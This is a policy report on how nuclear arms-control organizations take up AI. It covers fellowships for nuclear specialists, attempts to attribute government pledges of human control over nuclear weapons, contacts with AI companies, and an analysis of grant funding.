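| Employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| US armed forces and Department of War | 8 | Joint Staff (4), Air Force, European Command |
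| Civilian US agencies | 6 | Departments of Energy, State and Homeland Security |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories and plants | 4 | Lawrence Livermore (2), Sandia, Y-12 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center | 2 | – |
| International organizations | 2 | NATO, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs |
| Nongovernmental groups, a university and a philanthropic adviser | 4 | NTI, Union of Concerned Scientists, University of Maine System, Longview |

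The first three rows account for 18 of the 26 members. The foundation had described a gap in universities and civil society, but only the four people in the last row clearly come from those sectors or from philanthropy, though one of the eight in the first row works at the Naval Academy. IST's selection criteria help explain the difference, since the first one listed was an applicant's role and "proximity to decision-making."

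A good argument for choosing such people is that they could use what they learn within weeks, whereas a scholar would have to publish something and hope that an official read it. Members of the group brief senior generals, evaluate long-range missile crews, and run the secure communication lines between the State Department and foreign governments. Some develop technology for monitoring future arms control agreements. The program also directly addresses a complaint made at FAS's February 2026 meeting, that policymakers know too little about current models.

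However, the same knowledge could speed up the adoption of AI in nuclear systems. Some members are building software to support decisions about modernizing the American arsenal, and others are exploring how missile crews might use AI. A week with AI developers could make them more cautious, or it could convince them that the tools are ready. The sessions on testing are therefore probably the most valuable part. An officer who has watched testers make a model fail is better prepared to question a contractor, though no one can learn in five days to run the tests that FAS's fellow proposed for nuclear systems.

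The group's makeup also limits how much it can help relations between rivals. Its members are citizens of six countries, but none works for a Chinese or Russian institution. IST said it would favor applicants from the United States and allied and partner countries in the first year, and that it hoped to broaden the group later.

The 26 members of the cohort have since spent their week in the Bay Area, according to *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Catherine Murphy, who helps run IST's nuclear policy work, went with them. *Two Black Boxes*, the essay she wrote afterward, calls for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to build a shared understanding of each other's work. Because Murphy was on IST's staff and not a member of the cohort, her essay is better evidence of what IST hoped to teach than of what the members learned.

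Her point also applies to the program itself, which trains only nuclear specialists. Another program, the AIxNuclear Research Fellowship, tries to teach both groups by pairing an AI specialist with a nuclear specialist for ten months of part-time research. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the Council on Strategic Risks publish the pairs' reports.

### The Convergence Fellowship

The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security group that received one of Longview's first nuclear grants, also has a general fellowship on AI and national security, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for FAS's project on AI and global risks. MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* reproduces the call for applications, which closed in October 2025.

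The fellowship began that November and was due to end in July 2026. Fellows attended six 90-minute classes, half of them online, with required reading and guest speakers. They also took part in two scenario exercises about possible futures for AI and its military use. The last event was a day of "matrix games," in which players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. These games were about how a conflict might escalate if armed forces had superintelligence.

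The classes total only nine hours, so the fellowship depends heavily on the exercises. These suit the study of superintelligent AI because nobody can observe it yet. IST can show its members a working model and let them find its faults, but the Council on Strategic Risks cannot do the same with a superintelligent one. A game can reveal that players would misread each other in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence of what a superintelligent system would do, because the scenario's writers have to decide that in advance.

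Nuclear specialists were eligible, as were diplomats, lawyers, scientists, congressional staff and people in counterterrorism. The council named arms control and verification among the kinds of experience it wanted. Applicants had to be US citizens and usually needed at least ten years' experience, but they did not need to know much about AI.

Like the Accelerator, this fellowship is something a nuclear specialist could do without leaving their job. The main difference is that IST teaches people about AI in nuclear systems, while the Council on Strategic Risks concentrates on artificial general intelligence and what it would mean for national security, which is closer to risk from frontier AI itself.

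### Moving into AI governance

A fellowship in AI policy would better suit a nuclear specialist who wants to change fields. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, runs one for people who "want to develop a career in AI policy" (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*). The program accepts people from government, universities and technical work, so nuclear experience is no barrier.

Few nuclear specialists seem to take this route. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* has short biographies of 28 people, and none mentions nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or safeguards. But security experience is common. The fellows include a Marine Corps pilot, a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, and an official from Britain's AI Security Institute who used to work at the Ministry of Defence. Yvette Bourcicot, whose experience is closest to arms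 control, represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the UN and co-wrote the Pentagon's first governance framework for weapons that use AI.

Another fellow, Maximus Rafla, is a computer science student interested in using hardware to verify what AI developers do, the subject where safeguards experience would help most. People from AI policy or computing also wrote most of the main proposals for verifying limits on compute. The fellows' biographies are short and may leave out earlier nuclear work, and they don't show whether nuclear specialists applied and were rejected or never applied.

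At least one nuclear specialist, former IAEA officer Christina Krawec, made much of the move into AI through fellowships. She held two AI fellowships and brought her own nuclear knowledge to them.

The Federation of American Scientists has a nuclear program and an AI program. In 2025 it offered a bootcamp for open-source nuclear analysts to make the work easier to enter and to form a community that later groups could join. The announcement does not mention AI, and the course trains people for nuclear analysis, but Krawec's study of data centers shows that the same skill with satellite images can be useful in AI governance.

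Fellows in FAS's other program, the AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, develop detailed policies on subjects such as testing frontier models for government use and protecting against biological threats. The program had 3,700 applicants in 2026, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). That is about 25 times as many as applied to IGCC's nuclear boot camp.

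The comparison is not entirely fair, because far more people can plausibly apply to work on AI policy than on nuclear weapons, and the Accelerator wanted people with seven to ten years of experience. Still, a talented graduate undecided between the two fields will find many more peers in AI. This is a problem for nuclear organizations hoping to replace the people who left after MacArthur's withdrawal, and a course that teaches AI to established nuclear specialists does not solve it.

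### Evidence of results

So far, the evidence mainly shows that people want this training and that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reached the officials it was looking for with its program. IST is already recruiting a 2027 group, according to its *Call for Applications*, before anyone could know what the first group did with its training. This is normal for a two-year grant.

The obvious way to evaluate an AI policy fellowship is to see where its fellows work a few years later. That would be a poor measure for the Accelerator, because a member who left the Joint Staff for an AI company would count as a success but arguably be a loss for the program. IST would need to know whether members made different decisions in their nuclear jobs, for example by demanding another test before approving software. Much of that evidence may stay secret, since 18 of the 26 members work for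 the armed forces, government agencies or weapons laboratories.

Career paths are easier to follow, but they can give a misleading picture of a fellowship's effect. Michelle Parker, one of the 2026 AI policy fellows, is also a fellow in AI and national security at the Council on Strategic Risks. Her title suggests that she took part in the Convergence Fellowship, although her biography does not name it. She is the first director of AI at NetHope, which works with international humanitarian organizations. A count of alumni now working on AI would include her, but she may have worked on AI before either fellowship.

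Comparing members with rejected applicants would be more informative. IST turned away about 75 people who were also interested in AI and nuclear policy. It could ask both groups the same questions about AI before the course and again two years later, including whether their jobs now involve AI. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. If 20% of the rejected applicants had taken on AI duties, the share among the 26 members would have to reach about 50% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding the 2027 group would help, but part of any difference might still come from IST having selected the people closest to power.

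The policy labs could provide evidence sooner. If IST publishes the tools that members develop there, outside specialists can judge whether the tools are more precise than the general calls for human control that nuclear organizations have made since 2018.

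## What their convening and government contacts achieved on AI

The Accelerator's first members are only now finishing their course, so it is too early to know whether they will change any decision. But nuclear organizations have been advising governments about AI for longer. NTI published its recommendations on AI and nuclear weapons in 2021, so governments have had time to act on such advice.

An organization should get credit for a government decision only if it proposed the decision before officials made it, the decision matched the proposal, and the organization had a documented way to reach those officials. An organization could meet this standard without having had any influence, since others may have wanted the same thing, or could have had influence without meeting it, because private talks leave few traces. Of four government decisions that might qualify, only the American fail-safe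 review clearly does, and it was not mainly about AI.

### The American fail-safe review

In the early 1990s Sam Nunn, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the first Bush administration to have outsiders examine the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead the review. Her commission produced more than 50 measures against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024).

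In March 2020 Nunn, by then co-chair of NTI, proposed that every nuclear-armed country conduct such a review. He and Ernest Moniz repeated the idea in *Foreign Affairs* that December, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*. A year later Congress used its annual defense act to require the defense secretary to conduct a new American review in a similar way to Kirkpatrick's. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI says in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* that it worked with Congress to obtain the requirement.

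This is good evidence of influence. Nunn made the proposal first, he had once chaired one of the committees that write the defense act, and Congress modeled its review on the one he had supported. But the account comes from NTI and its partners, and Congress might have ordered a review anyway, because the military was replacing old nuclear equipment with digital systems that hackers could attack.

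NTI also based its case mainly on hacking. Its campaign grew out of the 1992 review and two NTI reports on cyber threats. NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* gives cyber threats as its example of a new risk and does not mention AI. The government has kept the review's results secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered AI. In September 2026 NTI was still calling for reviews that take AI into account.

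NTI has also tried to persuade other governments. Since 2024 it has supported workshops with people from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The European Leadership Network (ELN) and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network have run the workshops with a grant from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The organizers also published a paper on how to translate "fail-safe" into Chinese. NTI describes the participants as experts and officials, while ELN calls its partners nongovernmental. Neither reports that any of the five governments has ordered a review.

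### Versions of the same promise

The other three decisions are versions of a promise that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. Kimball listed several versions in the notes to his July 2026 speech, and the table compares the main ones.

| Date | Document | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Working paper by the United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Statement of national policy |
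| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US defense act, Section 1638 | The carrying out of a president's decision on nuclear use | Statement of policy in a law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's draft defense bill | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Ban, if it becomes law |

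In 2022 the three governments already described human control as long-standing policy. Their statement also covered the people who supply a leader with information, as did the American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, but most later versions did not. The State Department put the same words in a 2023 draft declaration on military AI but dropped them from the published version.

NTI had recommended a declaration of this kind in 2021. But the AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired made a similar recommendation that year, and as an official body it had its own access to the government.

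### Biden and Xi

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing nuclear use without a human, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He was speaking at the Arms Control Association's annual meeting, as Echols reported in *US ready for nuclear talks with Russia and China without preconditions*. The association had access to one of the most important officials, but Sullivan was announcing a plan the administration already had, so the speech is weak evidence that the association influenced it.

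Others in Washington who didn't work for nuclear organizations had the same idea. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), an analyst from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to discuss the subject with China.

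Sullivan wrote in an Arab News article that agreement still took more than a year of negotiation. Chinese officials tended to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would also be separating itself from Russia by agreeing. Sullivan told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that American and Chinese officials held a first session on AI in Geneva in 2024.

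Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan called it the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on AI and national security.

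Unofficial talks were going on at the same time. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment took part in back-channel talks on AI and a Track 2 meeting in Beijing, and NTI's partners began their workshops on fail-safe reviews. These talks may have helped Chinese experts get used to the idea and explain it to officials. But there is no public evidence that any participant passed a proposal to either government, and Sullivan described a negotiation between officials.

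### The US defense acts

In 2023 three Democrats and a Republican in Congress, led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, sought to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons. The House approved a version the next year. According to *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, it would have barred using federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control.

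The final act for fiscal year 2025 was weaker. The relevant section, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with ways AI could help nuclear forces, such as strengthening early-warning networks. It then states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision. The section neither prohibits spending nor sets a penalty.

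The AI advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the section and led a coalition that included arms control experts, AI safety researchers and former defense officials. Encode does not name any nuclear organization. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connects the policy with the one Biden and Xi had endorsed weeks earlier. Their statement may have helped the final text, but it cannot explain the House's stricter version, which came before it.

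Congress returned to the subject on June 10, 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defense bill. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses of military AI. A Pentagon testing office would check the systems under realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

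The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) may have strengthened support for the launch ban. Its March policy options had included using the defense bill to reinforce limits on AI in nuclear decisions, and its project had briefed policymakers. But the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and lawmakers had wanted such a ban since 2023.

AI groups lobbied the same committees that month. Leaders of three of them signed a letter asking for limits on autonomous weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president was among the signers. A footnote in the letter cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, so the Bulletin supplied evidence for a campaign run by other groups (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

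By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on June 2. Kimball asked for the same restriction in July. If Congress adopted the targeting ban, that would be somewhat better evidence of the Arms Control Association's influence than a launch ban, because fewer people have called for it. It would still be limited evidence, since Gillibrand proposed the ban before Kimball's speech.

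### The UN resolution

Mexico and other countries proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the text.

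Every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against the nuclear resolution, which was meant to change those states' behavior (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). A companion resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nuclear resolution got 49 fewer votes in favor, which suggests that many governments were willing to discuss military AI but not to make demands of nuclear powers. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the nuclear resolution's limits.

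The United States voted against both. Its delegation said the companion resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

There is no clear public evidence that a nuclear organization influenced Mexico's proposal. Countries without nuclear weapons have their own reasons to demand limits on those that have them. SIPRI points out that governments have also paid more attention to military AI since 2023, at the UN and at a series of international summits on its responsible use. The resolution did influence Kimball, who says his proposal that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI builds on an idea in it.

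ELN came closest to having a channel to government. In 2024 it published a framework of safeguards for new technology in nuclear decisions. Alexandra Bell, then an American arms control official and now president of the Bulletin, spoke about such a framework at an event held alongside a preparatory meeting for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference. But a different US administration was in office by the time of the UN vote, and it opposed the resolution.

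In their reports to the 2026 review conference, Russia and the United States did some of what the resolution had urged. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and Russia reported that human judgment plays the decisive role in its nuclear forces. The American wording closely resembles that of the 2022 paper, so the resolution may not have caused it. The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third consecutive time.

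### AI diplomacy and AI companies

People from these organizations have taken part in diplomacy on frontier AI, but seldom through their nuclear contacts. For example, the Carnegie Endowment reportedly helped with the first international scientific assessment of AI risk, and SIPRI attended the UN exchanges on military AI. Most of the people involved were specialists in AI, technology or law, whose contacts were separate from those their nuclear colleagues had built.

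There is no public sign that nuclear organizations took part in the official US-China session in Geneva. They have played a larger role in unofficial talks. NTI's work with Concordia AI on biological tests is the best example, since it brings together people who test AI models in both countries. The summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, were closer to the organizations' usual subjects. Kimball thought the summits had done important work, but had too broad an agenda to deal well with AI in nuclear operations and lacked American, Russian and Chinese support.

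AI companies attend some meetings on nuclear risk. Industry representatives attended the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable, and Pugwash invited some industry specialists to Rome. Leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic joined Nobel laureates and former heads of state at the Vatican in July, according to Djinis's *The pope, AI and nuclear war*. That assembly had more than 200 participants and started from Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). The pope's involvement probably did more to attract the companies than any nuclear organization did.

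Attendance is also a low standard, because a company can send someone to a meeting without changing how it trains or releases a model. There is little public evidence that these meetings led to such a change. NTI's biology forum is more practically relevant to companies, because they could use its work on testing directly. Apart from that, no nuclear organization is publicly known to have a standing role advising a leading AI laboratory.

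Some nuclear specialists doubt that courting AI companies is worthwhile. Oliver Meier opposed relying on them in the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI* (2026), a commentary published after the pope invited Anthropic cofounder Chris Olah to respond publicly to the encyclical. Meier recalled that Robert Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project scientists used their prestige in Washington to promote controls on the bomb, and failed. Meetings with companies can still be useful, since regulators need to know what the companies' models can do, but Meier's argument implies that organizations should judge these meetings by what governments learn from them rather than by who attends.

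### How far nuclear contacts carry over

Nuclear organizations spent decades getting to know a small number of governments, because only governments had the weapons. But private companies build most AI. Sullivan also stressed this difference from atomic weapons shortly before he left office, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Private firms matter even in war, where companies such as Palantir supplied data analysis for drone strikes in Ukraine, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

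Participants in FAS's February 2026 meeting found that people on each side also know little about the other's work, and Isabelle Williams of NTI wrote the same that September. A retired ambassador may know whom to call at a foreign ministry but not which team at an AI company decides whether a model is safe to release. NTI (2025) asked Congress to create new ways to engage commercial innovators, which suggests that existing connections were inadequate.

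American officials may not need an intermediary to reach AI laboratories either. Sullivan met leaders from all the frontier laboratories himself, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. Track 2 talks are valuable when governments cannot easily speak to each other. Contacts between American and Chinese experts are therefore harder to replace, because rivalry between the two countries limits what their officials and companies can discuss.

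Governments still decide how their armed forces use AI, what they buy and which technology they let companies export. The US defense act for fiscal year 2026, for example, created a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models, and security requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, according to LawAI, a research group on law and AI. The US government also controls exports of advanced chips. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, suggests that rival powers start with reciprocal steps to reduce risk, which nuclear diplomats have long experience arranging.

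This reply is convincing for AI in nuclear systems. Private companies build the software, but they cannot connect it to a missile without a government's permission, so a government that wants to keep AI out of a launch decision can do so. The reply is less convincing for frontier AI. When the Pentagon sets conditions for the models it buys, a company can still train a more dangerous model for its other customers. Export controls limit who gets chips abroad but do not restrict what American companies build with theirs.

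Even where governments have the power to act, nuclear organizations have no special access to them. Encode and other AI groups reached the same armed services committees within a few years of taking up the subject. Nunn's influence over the fail-safe review came partly from having chaired one of those committees, which few people at any of these organizations have done.

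## AI money and the dispute over the nuclear mission

Nuclear organizations pay for most of their AI work with grants, so the dispute over whether that work helps or harms their nuclear mission is partly about money. Since 2024, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, its partners and the Future of Life Institute have offered new grants. Most of the Carnegie Corporation's are not for AI, and the AI grants from all these funders total much less than the MacArthur Foundation used to give.

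### The new grants

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium of donors that had pledged up to $10.2 million to reduce nuclear dangers. Carnegie itself pledged up to $4 million of this over two years, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). The other members were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, an anonymous donor, and PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization that runs Open Nuclear Network. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* says the donors joined forces because most promising nuclear projects cost more than one donor can pay.

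The Carnegie Corporation passes proposals to the members, and each decides for itself which ones to support, according to Persbo and Seyle's *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025). The members do not pool their money. Persbo and Seyle both work for PAX sapiens.

This arrangement makes it easy to count the same money twice. In January 2026 the consortium announced 12 projects worth $5.44 million. On the same day the Carnegie Corporation announced 20 grants worth $8.2 million, and eight of those, worth $2,985,000, were its share of consortium projects. New America, a Washington think tank, appears in one list with $650,000 and in the other with $400,000, but it received $650,000 in all. Adding the consortium's pledge, its awards, Carnegie's January grants and the $3.2 million Carnegie announced in October 2025 gives about $27 million, but counting each grant once gives $13.9 million.

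Separately, the Future of Life Institute gave the $1.5 million for FAS's project on AI and global risk. It also gave the Bulletin $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and military systems, according to the institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025).

The MacArthur Foundation, meanwhile, has become a large funder of AI work. It joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years to give ordinary people a say in how AI develops, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The table lists the grants from all these donors and counts each grant once. Its entries for the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the consortium come from the corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), its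 *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) and its October announcement.

| Announced | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future of Life Institute | FAS | $1,500,000 | AI's effect on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks |
| July 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $315,975 | Articles on the power of AI developers |
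| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation | Arms Control Association | $500,000 | Safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations |
| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation | FAS, Princeton, RAND, Rhode Island School of Design | $2,000,000 | New technology's effect on mobile launchers, stability, deterrence and crisis decisions |
| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation | Foreign Policy Research Institute, University of Texas at Austin | $710,000 | Conflict and nuclear explosions in space |
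| January 2026 | Carnegie Corporation | Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | AI course for nuclear specialists |
| January 2026 | Carnegie Corporation | 11 other organizations | $4,845,000 | Nuclear research, dialogue, training and journalism |
| January 2026 | Consortium | Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | $385,000 | US-China confidence-building and new technology |
| January 2026 | Consortium | Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | Simulating nuclear escalation with AI |
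| January 2026 | Consortium | 10 other organizations | $4,604,000 | Escalation, crisis communication, space and China's arsenal |
| After Humanity AI's 2025 launch | MacArthur Foundation | AI Now Institute, Brookings and six others | $10,000,000 | AI and society |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI's pooled fund | Groups working on AI and society | $8,000,000 | AI for the public good |

### How much of the money is for AI

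Of the $13.9 million from the Carnegie Corporation and the consortium, only $900,000 (about 6%) went to projects whose stated subject is AI. The Arms Control Association and the Institute for Security and Technology received that money.

Another five grants, worth nearly $2.4 million, are for new technology in general and could include AI. The one to the Rhode Island School of Design probably does. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Tom Weis, who teaches there, and Alice Saltini, the specialist who had advised the EU on AI and nuclear weapons, named frontier AI models that reason through problems as the technology policymakers misunderstand most. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding group, will use AI as a tool to simulate how a crisis escalates. Even if all of these count as AI work, they and the two explicit AI grants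 make up 27% of the money.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) listed new technology first among five areas of interest, with AI as the first example. In its first round, the consortium chose 12 of nearly 500 applications. None of the 12 titles mentions AI, while three concern nuclear weapons or escalation in space and received $1.36 million between them. The list of winners doesn't show how many rejected proposals were about AI, so AI projects may have done worse than others, or few people may have proposed them.

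Longview's choices are the most surprising. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes its work on new military technology as having a "particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection." Longview helped pay for 10 of the 12 projects, but only the Perry World House one seems likely to deal with AI as a risk. It also makes grants outside the consortium, so this does not prove that it has neglected that focus. Longview counted more than $68 million in promising proposals, of which the consortium funded about 8%, so a shortage of good applicants does not explain the small number of awards overall.

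A second call, in which AI is less prominent, followed in April 2026 with grants of up to $1 million over three years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) names AI once, listing it with space and cyber as an area where a conflict could become entangled with nuclear forces. It also invites training programs that involve companies "at the forefront of emerging technologies." Applications closed on May 29, and the consortium expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter.

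Humanity AI has done little for nuclear groups so far. The MacArthur Foundation's first grants under the initiative went to eight organizations, according to its *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. None is a nonproliferation organization. The grant closest in subject gives the AI Now Institute, a research group, $2 million to expand its work on AI and national security. New America received $1 million for talks on AI and geopolitics. "Security" is one of Humanity AI's five priorities, but the examples given for it are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

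The initiative's pooled fund followed in May 2026 with $8 million in grants and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). It also gave $3 million to a project to hold discussions about AI in libraries, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. A nuclear organization could apply to the open call but would have to show why its work belonged there.

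Humanity AI expects to spend an average of $100 million a year, at least twice what all foundations together give to nuclear work. *The sorry state of nuclear security philanthropy* put that total at roughly $30 million to $40 million a year after MacArthur left. Very little of the philanthropic money for AI reaches nuclear organizations. The four grants in the table that went explicitly to AI work by nuclear groups, or to AI training for nuclear specialists, total $2.7 million. If the recipients spent it all in one year, it would replace less than a fifth of the $15 million to $20 million that the field loses annually without MacArthur.

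### The fear of dilution

The worry that nuclear expertise is disappearing predates the new AI grants, but competition from AI has strengthened it. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Gross argues that governments and foundations have moved money to pandemics, AI and climate change, making jobs in nuclear policy scarcer. Gross fears that the community of experts "may soon be too thin to meet future challenges," including the growth of China's arsenal.

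The end of New START made the shortage of experts worse. The treaty and its predecessors gave inspectors, analysts and diplomats regular practice in checking another country's missiles. Nothing in peacetime replaces that practice, and grants to study AI in early warning do not train inspectors. Gross describes a vicious circle in which a lack of experts makes a new treaty harder to negotiate and, without a treaty, fewer people become experts.

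AI work also uses staff who are hard to find. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network told the Carnegie Corporation that it is still unusual to know both nuclear weapons and machine learning. People who do are therefore in demand for every project on AI and nuclear weapons. In a small organization, the analyst who takes on an AI project would often have been following a missile program or briefing Congress on a treaty instead.

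These arguments mix two kinds of loss. Foundations may spend on AI the money they once spent on nuclear issues, or nuclear organizations that take up AI may spend less time on nuclear weapons. Gross's evidence is almost entirely about donors and governments. If nuclear groups refused all AI work, MacArthur's funding would not return, and the groups might also lose their grants from the Future of Life Institute.

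AI also cannot explain most of the decline. Persbo and Seyle cite figures from a MacArthur Foundation vice president, Mitchel Wallerstein, who counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Others, including the Ford Foundation, which is now a member of Humanity AI, withdrew from the field in the following decade. Persbo and Seyle partly blame the field itself for producing few new ideas, attracting few new people and not adapting when donors asked for evidence of results.

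### The argument for taking up AI

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thinks nuclear organizations have to take up AI because it has become part of the nuclear problem. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, he describes the arrival of AI as one more danger at a time when the United States, Russia and China are all modernizing their arsenals. He told the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026 that he agreed with its mission statement, which says the two technologies "can no longer be understood or governed" in isolation.

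His view has some support from the American military. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command was adding AI to the nuclear command system to "accelerate human decision-making." James McKeon, who manages nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, said the foundation was concerned that nobody can predict how this will complicate matters.

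Not all of his grantees agree that much has changed. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who direct Princeton's program on science and global security, saw "little evidence for significant changes in existing nuclear strategy" attributable to the past decade's technology. They thought countries were mostly buying newer versions of old weapons, and that companies and armed forces had an interest in exaggerating what the new technology would do.

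Kimball and the Princeton scholars Mian and Glaser could both be right, since software can add a new way for a warning system to fail without changing when a government plans to use nuclear weapons. But their disagreement affects how much nuclear groups should spend on AI. If Mian and Glaser are right, the size of arsenals and the policies for using them still matter most, and AI deserves a modest share of the field's attention.

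Supporters also expect the subject to attract donors and recruits. When the consortium began, Longview's Carl Robichaud said people might look back on it as the moment when "a new wave of expertise" entered the field, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. He was talking about the whole consortium, not only AI. So far there is little evidence that AI has attracted new donors. Longview and Founders Pledge had already funded nuclear work for years. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization that joined in January 2026, is a better example. Its interests include military uses of AI, according to its announcement, *GCF Joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*. But it joined because of the danger from nuclear weapons, and the announcement doesn't present AI as the main reason.

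Some people have moved into the nuclear field from AI work. Matthew Gentzel, for example, who helps manage Longview's nuclear fund, used to be a policy researcher at OpenAI and worked for the national AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. One such move is not evidence of a broader trend, and the Institute for Security and Technology's course for nuclear specialists teaches people who already work in the field.

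Gross worries about lost expertise but also gives the best historical argument for taking up new subjects. After the Cold War, arms control scholars lost their audience. Those who presented themselves as experts on nonproliferation kept their funding through the 1990s and 2000s while the wider field shrank. Gross concludes that groups survive when they connect their knowledge to something officials already worry about, and "those that wait to be rediscovered do not." But nonproliferation was still about nuclear weapons, so the precedent fits work on AI in nuclear command well, but not a project on the political power of AI companies.

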